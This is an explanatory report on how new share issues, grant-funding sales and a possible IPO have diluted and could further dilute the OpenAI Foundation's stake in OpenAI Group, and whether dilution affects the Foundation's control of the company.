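# Dilution of the OpenAI Foundation's stake and its effect on control of OpenAI

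## What the OpenAI Foundation owns and how it came to own it

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, consists of a charity and a business. The charity is the OpenAI Foundation (the Foundation), whose legal name is OpenAI, Inc. The business is OpenAI Group PBC (OpenAI Group, or the company), a corporation that builds and sells OpenAI's AI systems. In a restructuring known as the recapitalization, which took effect on 28 October 2025, the Foundation received 26% of OpenAI Group and special shares that let it appoint all of the company's directors.

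The Foundation is the only shareholder that takes part in appointing the board, so the others cannot outvote it on appointments, as they could outvote a 26% owner of an ordinary company. OpenAI Group has issued new shares since the recapitalization, which lowers the percentage held by every existing owner who does not buy more (dilution). The Foundation may also sell shares to pay for grants. Would it matter for control of OpenAI if the Foundation's minority stake became very small?

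The OpenAI Foundation controlled OpenAI for years while its reported share of the business was about 2%. Under the different arrangement then in place, it was also due all profits above a certain level, so this history may not be good evidence that control does not depend on the size of its stake.

### From nonprofit laboratory to capped-profit company

OpenAI's founders set it up in Delaware in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that it received $137 million in cash donations, plus computing credits. By 2019 its leaders thought they would need about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and donors were not going to supply that much. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

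The nonprofit therefore created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. Each investor or employee could receive a return up to a limit negotiated in advance, and anything beyond it belonged to the nonprofit. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, so a person who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds.

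The nonprofit also had a capped stake in the subsidiary. It received this stake in 2019 in exchange for some of its assets, at a price based on an independent valuation, as OpenAI's lawyers explained to California's attorney general in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025). The nonprofit therefore had both a limited claim, like an investor's, and a residual claim to whatever remained after everyone had reached their caps.

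The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary as its general partner, the partner that manages a partnership, so its control did not depend on either claim. Investors and employees were limited partners, and all of them signed agreements putting the subsidiary's duty to OpenAI's charter ahead of their returns.

The 2% figure dates from January 2023, when the news site Semafor reported the terms of a planned investment by Microsoft, which were not yet final. According to Fortune (2023), Microsoft would take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had earned back its initial investment. After that, Microsoft would hold 49%, other investors another 49%, and the nonprofit 2%. That November, Carrier Management (2023) presented the same split as the company's current ownership, without mentioning that Microsoft first had to earn back its investment. OpenAI has never published the true figure, so the 2% is best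 read as a reported share of capped profits and not as an ordinary shareholding.

### The plan to end control, and its reversal

In December 2024 OpenAI's board proposed to replace the capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation that would have ordinary stock. OpenAI wrote that investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness." The new corporation would run and control the business. The nonprofit would own shares in it, at a value determined by independent financial advisers. It would also hire its own staff and pursue charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

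A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company that names a public purpose in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document that it files with the state. Delaware enacted its law on such companies in 2013, according to Logan Donovan in *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. The directors must balance three things: the public benefit, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the interests of shareholders. That duty does not put a charity in charge. Under the December plan the nonprofit would have had only the powers of a minority shareholder, as Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) pointed out. (Not For Private Gain is a campaign by a former OpenAI employee and several legal advocates who opposed the restructuring.)

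The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, were already examining OpenAI's plans when the board changed course on 5 May 2025. In *Evolving OpenAI's structure*, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new corporation and also become a large shareholder in it. OpenAI still planned to remove the caps. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told employees that they had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong competitors. The need to raise money was a more pressing reason. Ten days after the announcement, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the existing structure, and that the investments OpenAI did secure were conditional on changing it.

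The size of the nonprofit's stake became clear gradually. Press reports in January 2025 put it at about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain converted to roughly 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation. In September, Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, said the stake would exceed $100 billion (Taylor, 2025, *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*). On 28 October, he announced the final figure of about $130 billion (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*).

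OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the percentages at closing. Quartz reported a valuation of $500 billion for the whole company, and the last dollar figure below is calculated from that.

| Holder at closing, 28 October 2025 | Share of OpenAI Group | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | roughly 27% | $135 billion |
| Current and former employees, other investors | 47% | $235 billion (calculated) |

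On the first day, Microsoft held a slightly larger stake than the Foundation but received no power to appoint directors.

### What the nonprofit exchanged

The 2% and 26% figures measure different things, so the rise from one to the other does not show a thirteenfold gain. The nonprofit gave up both of its old interests, the capped stake and the residual claim. In return it received ordinary shares, which give it a claim on the company's value from the first dollar, and a warrant, which is a right to more shares if the share price rises far enough.

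A simplified example compares the nonprofit's share of profits under the caps with a constant 26% share, leaving out the warrant and any dilution. It assumes that the caps totaled $1 trillion, a figure invented because OpenAI has not disclosed them, and that the nonprofit was due 2% of profits until the caps were reached and all profits after that.

| Total profits paid out | Old arrangement (2%, then everything above the caps) | New arrangement (26% throughout) |
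|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $1.5 trillion | $520 billion | $390 billion |
| $3 trillion | $2,020 billion | $780 billion |

The old arrangement becomes worth more to the charity than the new one at about $1.32 trillion, or 1.32 times the sum of the caps. Below that level the charity gains from the exchange, and far above it the charity loses most of what it would have had. Whether the exchange was good for the charity therefore depends on how likely OpenAI was to earn profits well beyond the caps, and on how high the caps really were.

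In 2019 OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and employees. The nonprofit's claim to the remainder would then have been by far its most valuable asset. The height of the caps is less certain. *The Information* and *The Economist* reported in 2023 that they would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change that OpenAI had not acknowledged, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would pass 200 times in four years and 600 times in ten, so investors could receive much more before the nonprofit received the remainder.

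There is still a reasonable case for the exchange. A residual claim pays nothing until the caps are reached, and it is worth little if the company cannot raise the money to compete. Shares have value now, and the Foundation can sell some to fund its work long before OpenAI reaches any cap. Delaware's attorney general also hired her own financial adviser, Moelis & Company, rather than rely on OpenAI's word alone, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Not For Private Gain argued that nobody outside could fully assess the outcome without the old caps and the terms of the warrant, and that the public had lost unless the new holdings matched the expected value of the old ones. That seems right, because a 26% holding, though large, does not by itself show that the charity received fair value.

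The exchange also changed how the charity's interest can shrink. New investors could delay the nonprofit's residual claim by adding their own capped claims ahead of it, but everything beyond the last cap still belonged to the nonprofit. An ordinary shareholding has no such protected remainder, because each new share takes a proportional part of everything the company will ever be worth.

### Three separate holdings

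Since the recapitalization the Foundation has held three things in OpenAI Group, and the 26% describes only the first of them.

- **Ordinary shares** give the Foundation its economic stake, the percentage of the company's value that belongs to it.
- **Class N stock**, which only the Foundation holds, carries the right to appoint the company's directors.
- **The warrant** entitles the Foundation to additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

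The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) (the California memorandum) records the terms of the recapitalization that OpenAI and the attorney general agreed on 27 October 2025. Under it, the Foundation keeps control and the sole power of appointment "so long as" it holds Class N stock, the second holding. The memorandum does not require the Foundation to hold a minimum percentage of ordinary shares. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), the Foundation still held its Class N stock as of September 2026, and the company had not amended its certificate since the restructuring.

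The other two holdings account for the Foundation's wealth. They were worth about $167 billion on 31 December 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Of that, $140.2 billion was equity and $26.8 billion was rights to shares, presumably the warrant. If so, about a sixth of the total depends on a right that may never produce a share. By September 2026 Not For Private Gain put the equity alone at close to $200 billion. A holding can rise in dollar value while it falls as a percentage of the company.

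### A company of 100 shares

Suppose a much smaller company has 100 ordinary shares, each worth $10, so the company is worth $1,000. A charity owns 26 of the shares. Its economic stake is 26%, worth $260, and if the company pays out $100 to its shareholders, the charity receives $26.

Ordinary shares usually carry one vote each, which would give the charity 26% of the votes. But a company's certificate of incorporation can separate voting rights from rights to profits. For example, it can create one special share that has no claim on profits but whose holder alone appoints the directors. If the charity holds that share, it chooses the whole board, even though 74% of the profits go to others.

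To raise cash, the company creates 25 new shares and sells them to an investor at $10 each, for a total of $250. This is called primary issuance because the company itself sells the shares and receives the money. The company's value just before the investment, $1,000, is its pre-money valuation. Adding the investor's $250 gives its post-money valuation, $1,250. The investor now owns 25 of 125 shares, or 20%. The charity still owns 26 shares worth $260, but its stake has fallen to 20.8%.

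Suppose instead that the charity needs cash. It sells 6 of its 26 shares to the investor for $60. This is a secondary sale, in which an existing owner sells existing shares and keeps the proceeds. The company receives nothing, and the number of shares stays at 100. The charity's stake falls to 20%, close to the result of the first transaction, but it now has $200 in shares and $60 in cash. In both cases it keeps the special share, and with it control of the board.

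OpenAI Group works on the same principles with far larger numbers, most of them private. Donovan reported that its certificate authorized 17.87 billion common shares and 5.5 billion preferred shares. Preferred shares often carry financial protections that common shares lack, so OpenAI's statement that all holders now own the same type of stock may be a simplification. Outsiders can't calculate the Foundation's current percentage from the authorized totals, which are upper limits on what the company may issue rather than counts of the shares people own. OpenAI does not publish a full table of its owners, so outsiders have to use the size and price of each new investment to estimate how far the Foundation's stake has fallen from 26%.

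## How issuing new shares shrinks the stake

OpenAI has sold new shares in two funding rounds since the recapitalization. By December 2026 these sales had probably reduced the Foundation's stake from 26% to about 23%. The stake will fall to about 22% once Amazon pays the rest of its promised investment. The 23% and 22% figures are estimates.

### The formula

After a company sells new shares, the percentage of a holder who bought none of them is:

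**old percentage × pre-money valuation ÷ post-money valuation**

If a company has N shares and sells new ones at p dollars each to raise I dollars, it creates I ÷ p shares. The total rises to N + I ÷ p, so every existing percentage is multiplied by N ÷ (N + I ÷ p). Multiplying the top and bottom of that fraction by p gives Np ÷ (Np + I), which is the pre-money valuation divided by the post-money valuation. In the company of 100 shares that raised $250, a 26% stake becomes 26% × 1,000 ÷ 1,250, or 20.8%.

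Dilution depends on the size of the investment relative to the company's value. When a company worth $1 trillion raises $20 billion by issuing new shares, each existing holder's percentage stake shrinks by about 2%, compared with about 17% if the company is worth $100 billion. Dilution compounds over successive rounds, so if new investors receive a tenth of the company in each of two rounds, an original holder keeps 81% of its original percentage.

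The formula covers only shares that investors buy at the stated price. OpenAI can also give new shares to its staff or to the owners of businesses it acquires. Estimates of the Foundation's stake based on funding rounds alone are therefore likely to be a little too high.

### The two funding rounds of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. According to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), Amazon would invest $50 billion, and the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank would each invest $30 billion. Other investors joined before the round closed on 31 March, including Microsoft, many investment firms, and individuals who invested over $3 billion through their banks. OpenAI (2026) reported a final total of $122 billion, at a post-money valuation of $852 billion.

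The new investors were to receive 14.3% of the company. The Foundation's estimated stake after the round is 26% × 730 ÷ 852, or 22.3%.

The second round began to bring in money in November. Investors had wired $11 billion on 6 November, and up to $9 billion more could follow, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). Six days later CNBC reported a total of $15 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not completed the round on 1 December and was seeking at most $20 billion.

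| Stage | Calculation | Foundation's stake |
|---|---|---|
| Recapitalization, October 2025 | Disclosed by OpenAI | 26% |
| March round, all $122 billion | 26% × 730 ÷ 852 | 22.3% (estimate) |
| November round at $11 billion | 22.3% × 1,239 ÷ 1,250 | 22.1% (estimate) |
| November round at $15 billion | 22.3% × 1,235 ÷ 1,250 | 22.0% (estimate) |
| November round at $20 billion | 22.3% × 1,230 ÷ 1,250 | 21.9% (estimate) |

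These calculations treat $1.25 trillion as the post-money valuation. If it is the pre-money valuation, the last figure is still 21.9%.

In September OpenAI wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but it lowered both targets when investors showed less interest than it expected. A lower valuation makes each dollar raised more dilutive, since $1 billion buys 0.071% of a company worth $1.4 trillion but 0.080% of one worth $1.25 trillion. But because OpenAI is also raising less, existing holders will lose about 1.6% of their percentage stakes, instead of the 2.1% they would have lost under the September plan.

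### Money promised but not yet paid

OpenAI described the $122 billion as "committed capital," and much of it was due later. Investors normally receive shares when they pay for them, so a promise to invest does not dilute existing shareholders until the money arrives.

The largest unpaid part is $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that this payment depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. Axios' *OpenAI opens the door to individual investors* gives the end of 2028 as the deadline for the listing. Nvidia and SoftBank were also paying in stages, each owing $10 billion on 1 July and another $10 billion on 1 October.

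That leaves about $47 billion due at the start: $15 billion from Amazon, $10 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, and $12 billion from everyone else. SoftBank has since made all of its payments, according to the Chinese news site 每经网 (*软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%*, 2026). The table assumes that Nvidia also paid on schedule and that Amazon's other $35 billion is still outstanding.

| Date | Paid from the March round | Foundation's estimated stake |
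|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | $47 billion | 24.4% |
| July 2026 | $67 billion | 23.8% |
| October 2026 | $87 billion | 23.2% |
| November 2026, with $15 billion from the second round | $87 billion | 23.0% |

OpenAI has not gone public, so Amazon probably still owes the $35 billion unless OpenAI has reached the milestone. When Amazon pays, the Foundation's stake will drop by about one percentage point, to the 22% in the earlier table.

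Amazon may also buy its remaining shares at a discount. SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) shows that the $730 billion pre-money valuation applied to all three of SoftBank's payments, including the one in October. If Amazon's terms are the same, its $35 billion will buy shares that would cost roughly $50 billion at the November price. Existing shareholders, including the Foundation, would bear the cost of that discount in proportion to their stakes.

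### Testing the estimates against disclosed stakes

Microsoft's reports are the best check on these estimates, because it is a listed company that must tell its shareholders about its OpenAI stake. When the recapitalization closed, Microsoft put its holding at "roughly 27 percent on an as-converted diluted basis, inclusive of all owners," in a statement that invest24 reproduced. An "as-converted" figure counts preferred shares as if their holders had already exchanged them for common shares. A "diluted" figure also counts some shares that the company has promised but not yet issued, such as those under staff options. The Foundation's 26%, Microsoft's 27% and the remaining 47% add up to 100%, so the Foundation's figure presumably has the same basis.

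Microsoft still reported a stake of about 27% in OpenAI on 31 December 2025, according to Game Industry Library's (2026) summary of its quarterly filing. The stake was also about 27% on 31 March 2026, just before the new funding arrived, according to a post on bubbles.town. By 30 June it was about 25%. Microsoft attributed the fall over the financial year to the recapitalization and "other funding activity."

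The formula gives nearly the same result. With $47 billion paid by the end of June, Microsoft's 27% would become 27% × 730 ÷ 777, or 25.4%. Counting the full $122 billion would give 23.1%, well below what Microsoft reported, so the comparison supports counting money when it arrives. Microsoft took part in the March round, which could have kept its percentage higher, but the amount it had paid toward its OpenAI commitments rose by only $0.1 billion that quarter. Its purchase was probably too small to affect the comparison.

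If the Foundation's stake shrank in the same proportion as Microsoft's, it was 26% × 25 ÷ 27, or 24.1%, on 30 June. Including the later payments lowers the estimate to about 22.6% for early December. Because the disclosed figures are rounded, a range of 22% to 23% is a better estimate.

SoftBank's disclosures also fit the formula, though they are a weaker test. The company held about 11% before the March round and about 13% after its last payment. The formula gives 13.5% without Amazon's remaining money and 12.9% with it, both close to 13%.

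The 26% starting figure may not account for another SoftBank payment, which SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) dates to 26 December 2025, two months after the recapitalization. If the figure leaves that payment out, the Foundation's stake would have fallen to 24.9% or less before 2026, and every estimate above would be roughly a percentage point too high.

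Microsoft still reported a 27% stake at the end of December, which suggests that the October percentages already allowed for SoftBank's $22.5 billion payment. Otherwise, Microsoft would have reported 26% or less. Issuing new shares for that amount at a valuation of $500 billion would have reduced its stake to about 25.8%. SoftBank had committed to the investment in March 2025, presumably at a lower price, which would have meant more new shares and a larger fall.

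The Foundation's own figures are less informative. It reported equity of $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, but converting that to a percentage would require the company's valuation on the same date. In February OpenAI described the stake as worth "over $180 billion." At a valuation of $730 billion, a 26% stake would be worth $190 billion, and $180 billion would be 24.7%. OpenAI may have rounded loosely, or new shares for staff may already have reduced the stake slightly before the round.

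### Whether the Foundation can prevent dilution

Some shareholders have a pre-emptive right, which lets them buy enough of each new issue to keep their percentage. In Delaware, shareholders have this right only if the company grants it. Other shareholders have anti-dilution protection, which gives them extra shares if the company later sells stock at a lower price than they paid.

The Foundation has no publicly known right of either kind. Not For Private Gain reviewed OpenAI's commitments to the two attorneys general, and neither right is among them. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to issue more Class N stock or to create other shares that vote on directors, but not to issue ordinary shares. A private contract could give the Foundation further rights. The warrant could add to the Foundation's holding, but not for many years.

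A pre-emptive right would have helped little anyway, because the Foundation would have had to pay for the shares. Keeping 26% through the March round would have cost 26% of $122 billion, or about $32 billion. That month, the Foundation announced plans to spend at least $1 billion on its charitable work over the next year. It could have raised $32 billion only by borrowing or by selling shares, and selling shares would have reduced the stake it was trying to keep.

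The Foundation can still influence how much its stake is diluted, because it appoints directors and a company's board normally approves new share issues. But those directors also need to raise money to run the company. If they protected the Foundation's percentage by refusing to issue shares, the Foundation might end up with a larger stake in a weaker company.

### Why a smaller percentage can be worth more

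Selling new shares at a fair price does not make existing holders poorer. Just before the March round, the Foundation's 26% stake in a company worth $730 billion was worth $190 billion. Just after it, the Foundation's 22.3% stake in a company worth $852 billion was also worth $190 billion. The Foundation owned a smaller part of a company that had, or would have, $122 billion more.

The stake's value increased from $130 billion because the share price rose between October and February, as OpenAI's valuation went from $500 billion to $730 billion. The share price rose again before November.

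| Date | Valuation of OpenAI Group | Foundation's stake | Value of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $500 billion | 26% | $130 billion |
| March 2026 | $852 billion | 22.3% (estimate) | $190 billion (estimate) |
| November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | 21.9% (estimate) | $274 billion (estimate) |

The last two rows count all the committed money. On those assumptions, the Foundation's percentage stake fell by about a sixth in 13 months, while the value of its shares more than doubled.

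Microsoft's percentage also fell, but it recorded net gains of $6.5 billion on its OpenAI investment in the year to June 2026, mostly from the recapitalization. The largest part was a "dilution gain," an accounting effect that arises when new investors pay more per share than the company's net assets per share. Suppose the company of 100 shares has only $200 of net assets on its books, of which a 26% holder's portion is $52. After the company raises $250 by selling 25 shares, it has $450 of net assets, and the holder's 20.8% of that is $93.60. The market value of the holder's shares stays at $260.

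The benefit disappears when the share price falls. In a "down round," a company sells new shares for less than investors paid in the previous round, so existing holders lose both percentage and value. Suppose OpenAI needed another $100 billion after the November round. At a pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion, the Foundation's stake would go from 21.9% to 20.3% and still be worth $274 billion. If the valuation had first dropped to $500 billion, the stake would go to 18.3%, worth about $110 billion. The lower share price, not the sale, would cause the whole dollar loss. The percentage would fall further because the company would have to sell two and a half times as many shares to raise the same sum.

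Anti-dilution protection for other investors could make a down round, in which a company sells shares at a lower price than before, worse for the Foundation. Suppose the investor who bought 25 shares at $10 in the smaller company had a full ratchet, the strictest kind of protection, and the company later sold shares at $5. The investor's 25 shares would convert into 50, as if it had paid $5 for each. The charity's 26 shares would then fall from 20.8% of the total to 17.3%, before counting the shares sold in the new round. Investors more often accept a milder version that adjusts for the size of the new round. SoftBank holds preferred shares in OpenAI, the type that usually carries such protection, but its announcement does not describe how they convert other than on a listing.

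The dollar values in the table also depend on headline valuations, which value every share in the company at the price of the newest ones, even when the newest ones carry better rights. Microsoft wrote in its annual report that its "liquidation rights and priorities" in OpenAI differ from its underlying ownership interest, so it would not simply receive its percentage if OpenAI were wound up. If others have a prior claim on the company's assets, the Foundation's ordinary shares could be worth less than its percentage suggests, especially if the company did badly.

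### Shares for staff and acquisitions

Technology companies commonly pay staff partly in shares. The company receives work instead of cash, but the new shares dilute existing holders just as shares sold for cash do. If OpenAI issued $20 billion of shares to staff in a year while it was worth $1.25 trillion, every other holder would lose 1.6% of its percentage stake, as much as in a $20 billion funding round. When employees later sell those shares to investors, the secondary sale causes no further dilution.

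The 26% may already include part of this effect. If the October percentages were calculated on a diluted basis, they counted the shares that OpenAI had promised to staff by then, and only shares promised beyond that amount would reduce the Foundation's stake further.

Buying a company with new shares dilutes the Foundation's stake as a funding round does, except that OpenAI receives a business instead of cash. If OpenAI, valued at $1.25 trillion, bought a company for $10 billion in new shares, the Foundation's stake would fall from 21.9% to 21.7%. Paying cash would cause no dilution at the time, though OpenAI might have to raise the cash from investors later.

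Microsoft's figures give a rough limit on how many shares OpenAI issued to staff and for acquisitions up to June 2026. New investment alone would have reduced Microsoft's stake from 27% to 25.4%, and Microsoft reported about 25%. If these figures were exact, staff and acquisition shares would come to about 1.5% of the company. Because the percentages are rounded, the true amount could be anywhere from nothing to about 5%. Funding rounds probably caused more of the dilution over these eight months, but several years of share awards could cause as much as another big round.

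### A stock market listing

In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the general public and lists them on an exchange. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had submitted a confidential S-1, the registration document that US regulators review before a listing. It had not decided on the timing of an IPO, according to Wehner (2026) in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*.

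In September, Sam Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" and postponed the listing to 2027 (Garfinkle 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). By 1 December, OpenAI expected to list in the first half of that year.

A listing could reduce the Foundation's percentage in two ways. First, OpenAI would probably sell new shares. If it raised $60 billion at a pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion, the Foundation's estimated 21.9% would become 20.9%. Second, if Amazon had not yet paid its $35 billion, a listing would meet the condition on that payment. The 21.9% already includes that money, so the payment would lower only the stake based on payments so far. The preferred shares that SoftBank bought would automatically convert to common shares, which should not change the as-converted percentages unless an adjustment gave their holders extra shares.

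OpenAI is likely to need more outside money even after it lists. Deutscher cited a July report by *The Information* that put the company's chip and data center commitments above $665 billion, more than 30 times the maximum it is seeking in the November round. Revenue and borrowing can cover some of that without diluting shareholders, but the bank credit line OpenAI announced in March is only about $4.7 billion.

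The listing should also settle much of the uncertainty about the Foundation's current stake. OpenAI will have to publish its registration document before it sells shares, and US rules require that document to list holders of more than 5% of the company's voting stock. The Foundation's exact holding would then be on record for the first time since October 2025.

### The proposal to give the US government 5%

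OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies, including itself, each give the US government a 5% equity stake. Not For Private Gain pointed out in September that OpenAI had not made clear whether its 5% would be new shares or existing ones, possibly including the Foundation's.

The funding formula does not apply to a gift of shares, because OpenAI receives no new money. If OpenAI created enough new shares to give the government 5% of the enlarged total, every existing holder would keep 95% of its previous percentage. The table starts from an estimated stake of 21.9% and a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

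| Where OpenAI's 5% comes from | Foundation's stake afterward | Foundation's loss |
|---|---|---|
| New shares | 20.8% | $14 billion |
| All existing holders, in proportion to their stakes | 20.8% | $14 billion |
| The Foundation alone | 16.9% | $62.5 billion |

Issuing new shares has the same effect on ownership as collecting existing shares from all shareholders in proportion to their holdings. Taking all the shares from the Foundation instead would shrink its stake by more than four times as much and leave other shareholders' stakes unchanged. Not For Private Gain objected that this would also favor OpenAI over its competitors, because OpenAI's investors would escape the dilution that its competitors' investors would bear. The group asked OpenAI to confirm that the shares would not come from the nonprofit's assets.

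That request is reasonable because the Foundation's directors owe their duties to the charity and its mission. Other shareholders own more than three quarters of OpenAI Group, so it is hard to see how the directors could justify having the Foundation pay the whole cost of a gift that the company proposed.

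## Selling shares to pay for grants

The Foundation has committed $25 billion to charitable work, but almost all its wealth is stock in a company that has not yet gone public. Selling $25 billion of shares at the November valuation would lower its stake by 2 percentage points, about half as much as the 2026 funding rounds will. The Foundation is not currently subject to the tax rules for private foundations, which would require it to give much faster.

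A rise in OpenAI's share price increases the value of the Foundation's stake but does not give the Foundation money to spend. To make large grants, it has to sell shares, borrow, get cash from someone else, or give away the shares themselves.

### Commitments and grants so far

Taylor announced the $25 billion commitment when the recapitalization closed. It covers health and curing diseases, as well as "AI resilience," meaning technical protection against the risks of AI. Taylor gave no deadline, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that OpenAI declined to provide a timeline.

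According to *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026), the Foundation's March 2026 target of at least $1 billion within a year also covers community programs and work on jobs. Only part of that sum therefore counts toward the $25 billion.

| Period | Grants |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $7.6 million |
| 2025 | About $41 million, to more than 200 organizations |
| Roughly April to early December 2026 | $1 billion approved, of which the Foundation has paid several hundred million |

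The 2024 figure comes from OpenAI's tax return for that year, and the 2026 figures come from 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report. Nearly all the 2025 money was given in one $40.5 million round of grants to community nonprofits in December. The same program awarded another $9.5 million in June 2026 and planned $50 million more for later in the year, according to Inside Philanthropy (2026). Most of the $1 billion must therefore be for other programs.

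The Foundation approved $1 billion in about eight months, so it has met its March target early if approvals count. But charities often pay large grants in installments, and much of the money has not been paid yet.

### The 2025 tax return

*The New York Times* obtained the Foundation's Form 990 for 2025, the public tax return that US charities file each year, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the newspaper's report. The Foundation had about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025.

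The Foundation reported $140.2 billion of equity at the end of the year, which is $10.2 billion more than 26% of OpenAI's October valuation of $500 billion. The most likely explanation is that the share price rose. If the Foundation still owned 26% on 31 December, its figure implies that the whole company was worth about $539 billion, which is between the October valuation and the $730 billion that investors accepted in February. An appraiser may also have valued the ordinary shares below the headline price. The Foundation's $26.8 billion of share rights does not explain the gap, because the return lists the rights separately and the 26% excludes them.

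Little of this wealth was ever cash, as the $14 million shows. The Foundation has since paid out many times that amount, so it must have received more money, but the source is not public.

### Ways to raise cash

OpenAI could organize a sale. In October 2025 it let more than 600 current and former employees sell $6.6 billion of shares, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires who each cashed out*. Each person could sell at most $30 million, and only shares they had owned for at least two years. The Foundation would need very different terms, because $25 billion is almost four times that sale's total. OpenAI could also buy shares from the Foundation with its own money. Those shares would cease to exist, so the Foundation's percentage would fall slightly less than if an outside investor bought them.

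The Foundation could instead find its own buyers. Thrive Capital, an investment firm with a large OpenAI holding, was selling part of its stake in August 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Thrive Capital’s first investor letter shows how completely OpenAI has come to*). But the likely buyers are the same investors OpenAI is asking for new money, and they offered less in November than OpenAI had wanted. A large sale by the Foundation could compete with the company's fundraising and lower the share price for both.

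A stock market listing would give the Foundation a much bigger market for its shares. According to Jones, in *Enterprise Foundations*, OpenAI hopes to raise at least $60 billion from its IPO. The Foundation could sell some of its own shares in the same offering. Otherwise it would probably have to wait, because the banks that manage an IPO usually ask existing shareholders to sign a lock-up, a promise not to sell for a set period, commonly 180 days. If OpenAI listed in the first half of 2027, a 180-day lock-up would end between July and December of that year.

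After the lock-up, US securities rules would still restrict the Foundation's sales because it controls the company. In any three months, a controlling holder can sell no more than 1% of the company's listed shares or one week's average trading volume, whichever is larger, unless it registers the sale with the regulator. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 1% is $12.5 billion, so the Foundation could sell $25 billion in about six months. It would also have to avoid trading on inside information, and nearly all its directors sit on the company's board, so it would probably sell at fixed times or under a plan made in advance.

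Borrowing against the shares would raise cash without reducing the stake, but the Foundation would owe interest and eventually have to repay the loan, probably by selling shares. Suppose it borrowed $10 billion against $30 billion of shares, and the lender required the pledged shares to stay worth at least twice the loan. If the share price fell by half, the pledged shares would be worth $15 billion, and the Foundation would have to pledge another $5 billion of shares or repay part of the loan, probably by selling shares at the lower price.

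Dividends are an expensive way to fund the Foundation, because OpenAI would have to pay every other shareholder too. With a stake of about 22%, the Foundation would receive $1 billion only if OpenAI paid out about $4.6 billion in total. OpenAI is raising billions from investors, so it has little reason to pay out that much.

OpenAI could also give cash to the Foundation alone. The California memorandum already requires the company to provide the Foundation with staff and other resources at no cost, but investors might object to gifts as large as the Foundation's grants. They would bear most of the expense, since each dollar the company gives away would reduce the value of the Foundation's stake by only about 22 cents.

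The same arithmetic is a concern when the Foundation pays for something the company would otherwise have funded. Not For Private Gain raised this concern about RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. The Foundation is a founding partner, whereas Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute from their businesses.

Finally, the Foundation could grant shares instead of cash. This lowers its stake as much as a sale would, and the recipient then has to find a buyer. A university endowment might manage that, but a small community group would find it hard until OpenAI is publicly traded.

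The table compares the effects of raising $10 billion by each method, starting from an estimated stake of 21.9% and a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

| Method | Foundation's stake afterward (estimate) | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sale to outside investors | 21.1% | Future gains on the shares |
| Sale to OpenAI itself | 21.3% | The company has $10 billion less to spend |
| Loan | 21.9% until repayment | Interest, and forced sales if the price falls |
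| Dividend | 21.9% | The company must pay out about $46 billion |
| Gift from OpenAI | 21.9% | Other shareholders bear about $7.8 billion |
| Grants of shares | 21.1% | Recipients must sell or hold the shares |

### Whether the Foundation has sold shares

No sale by the Foundation is publicly known, but this is weak evidence that none has happened, because a sale large enough to cover its grants so far would be too small to see in the published percentages. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, $500 million is 0.04% of the company. The Foundation's 2025 tax return became public only in December 2026, so its 2026 return may not appear until late 2027. OpenAI's registration document for the IPO could show sooner whether the Foundation has sold shares.

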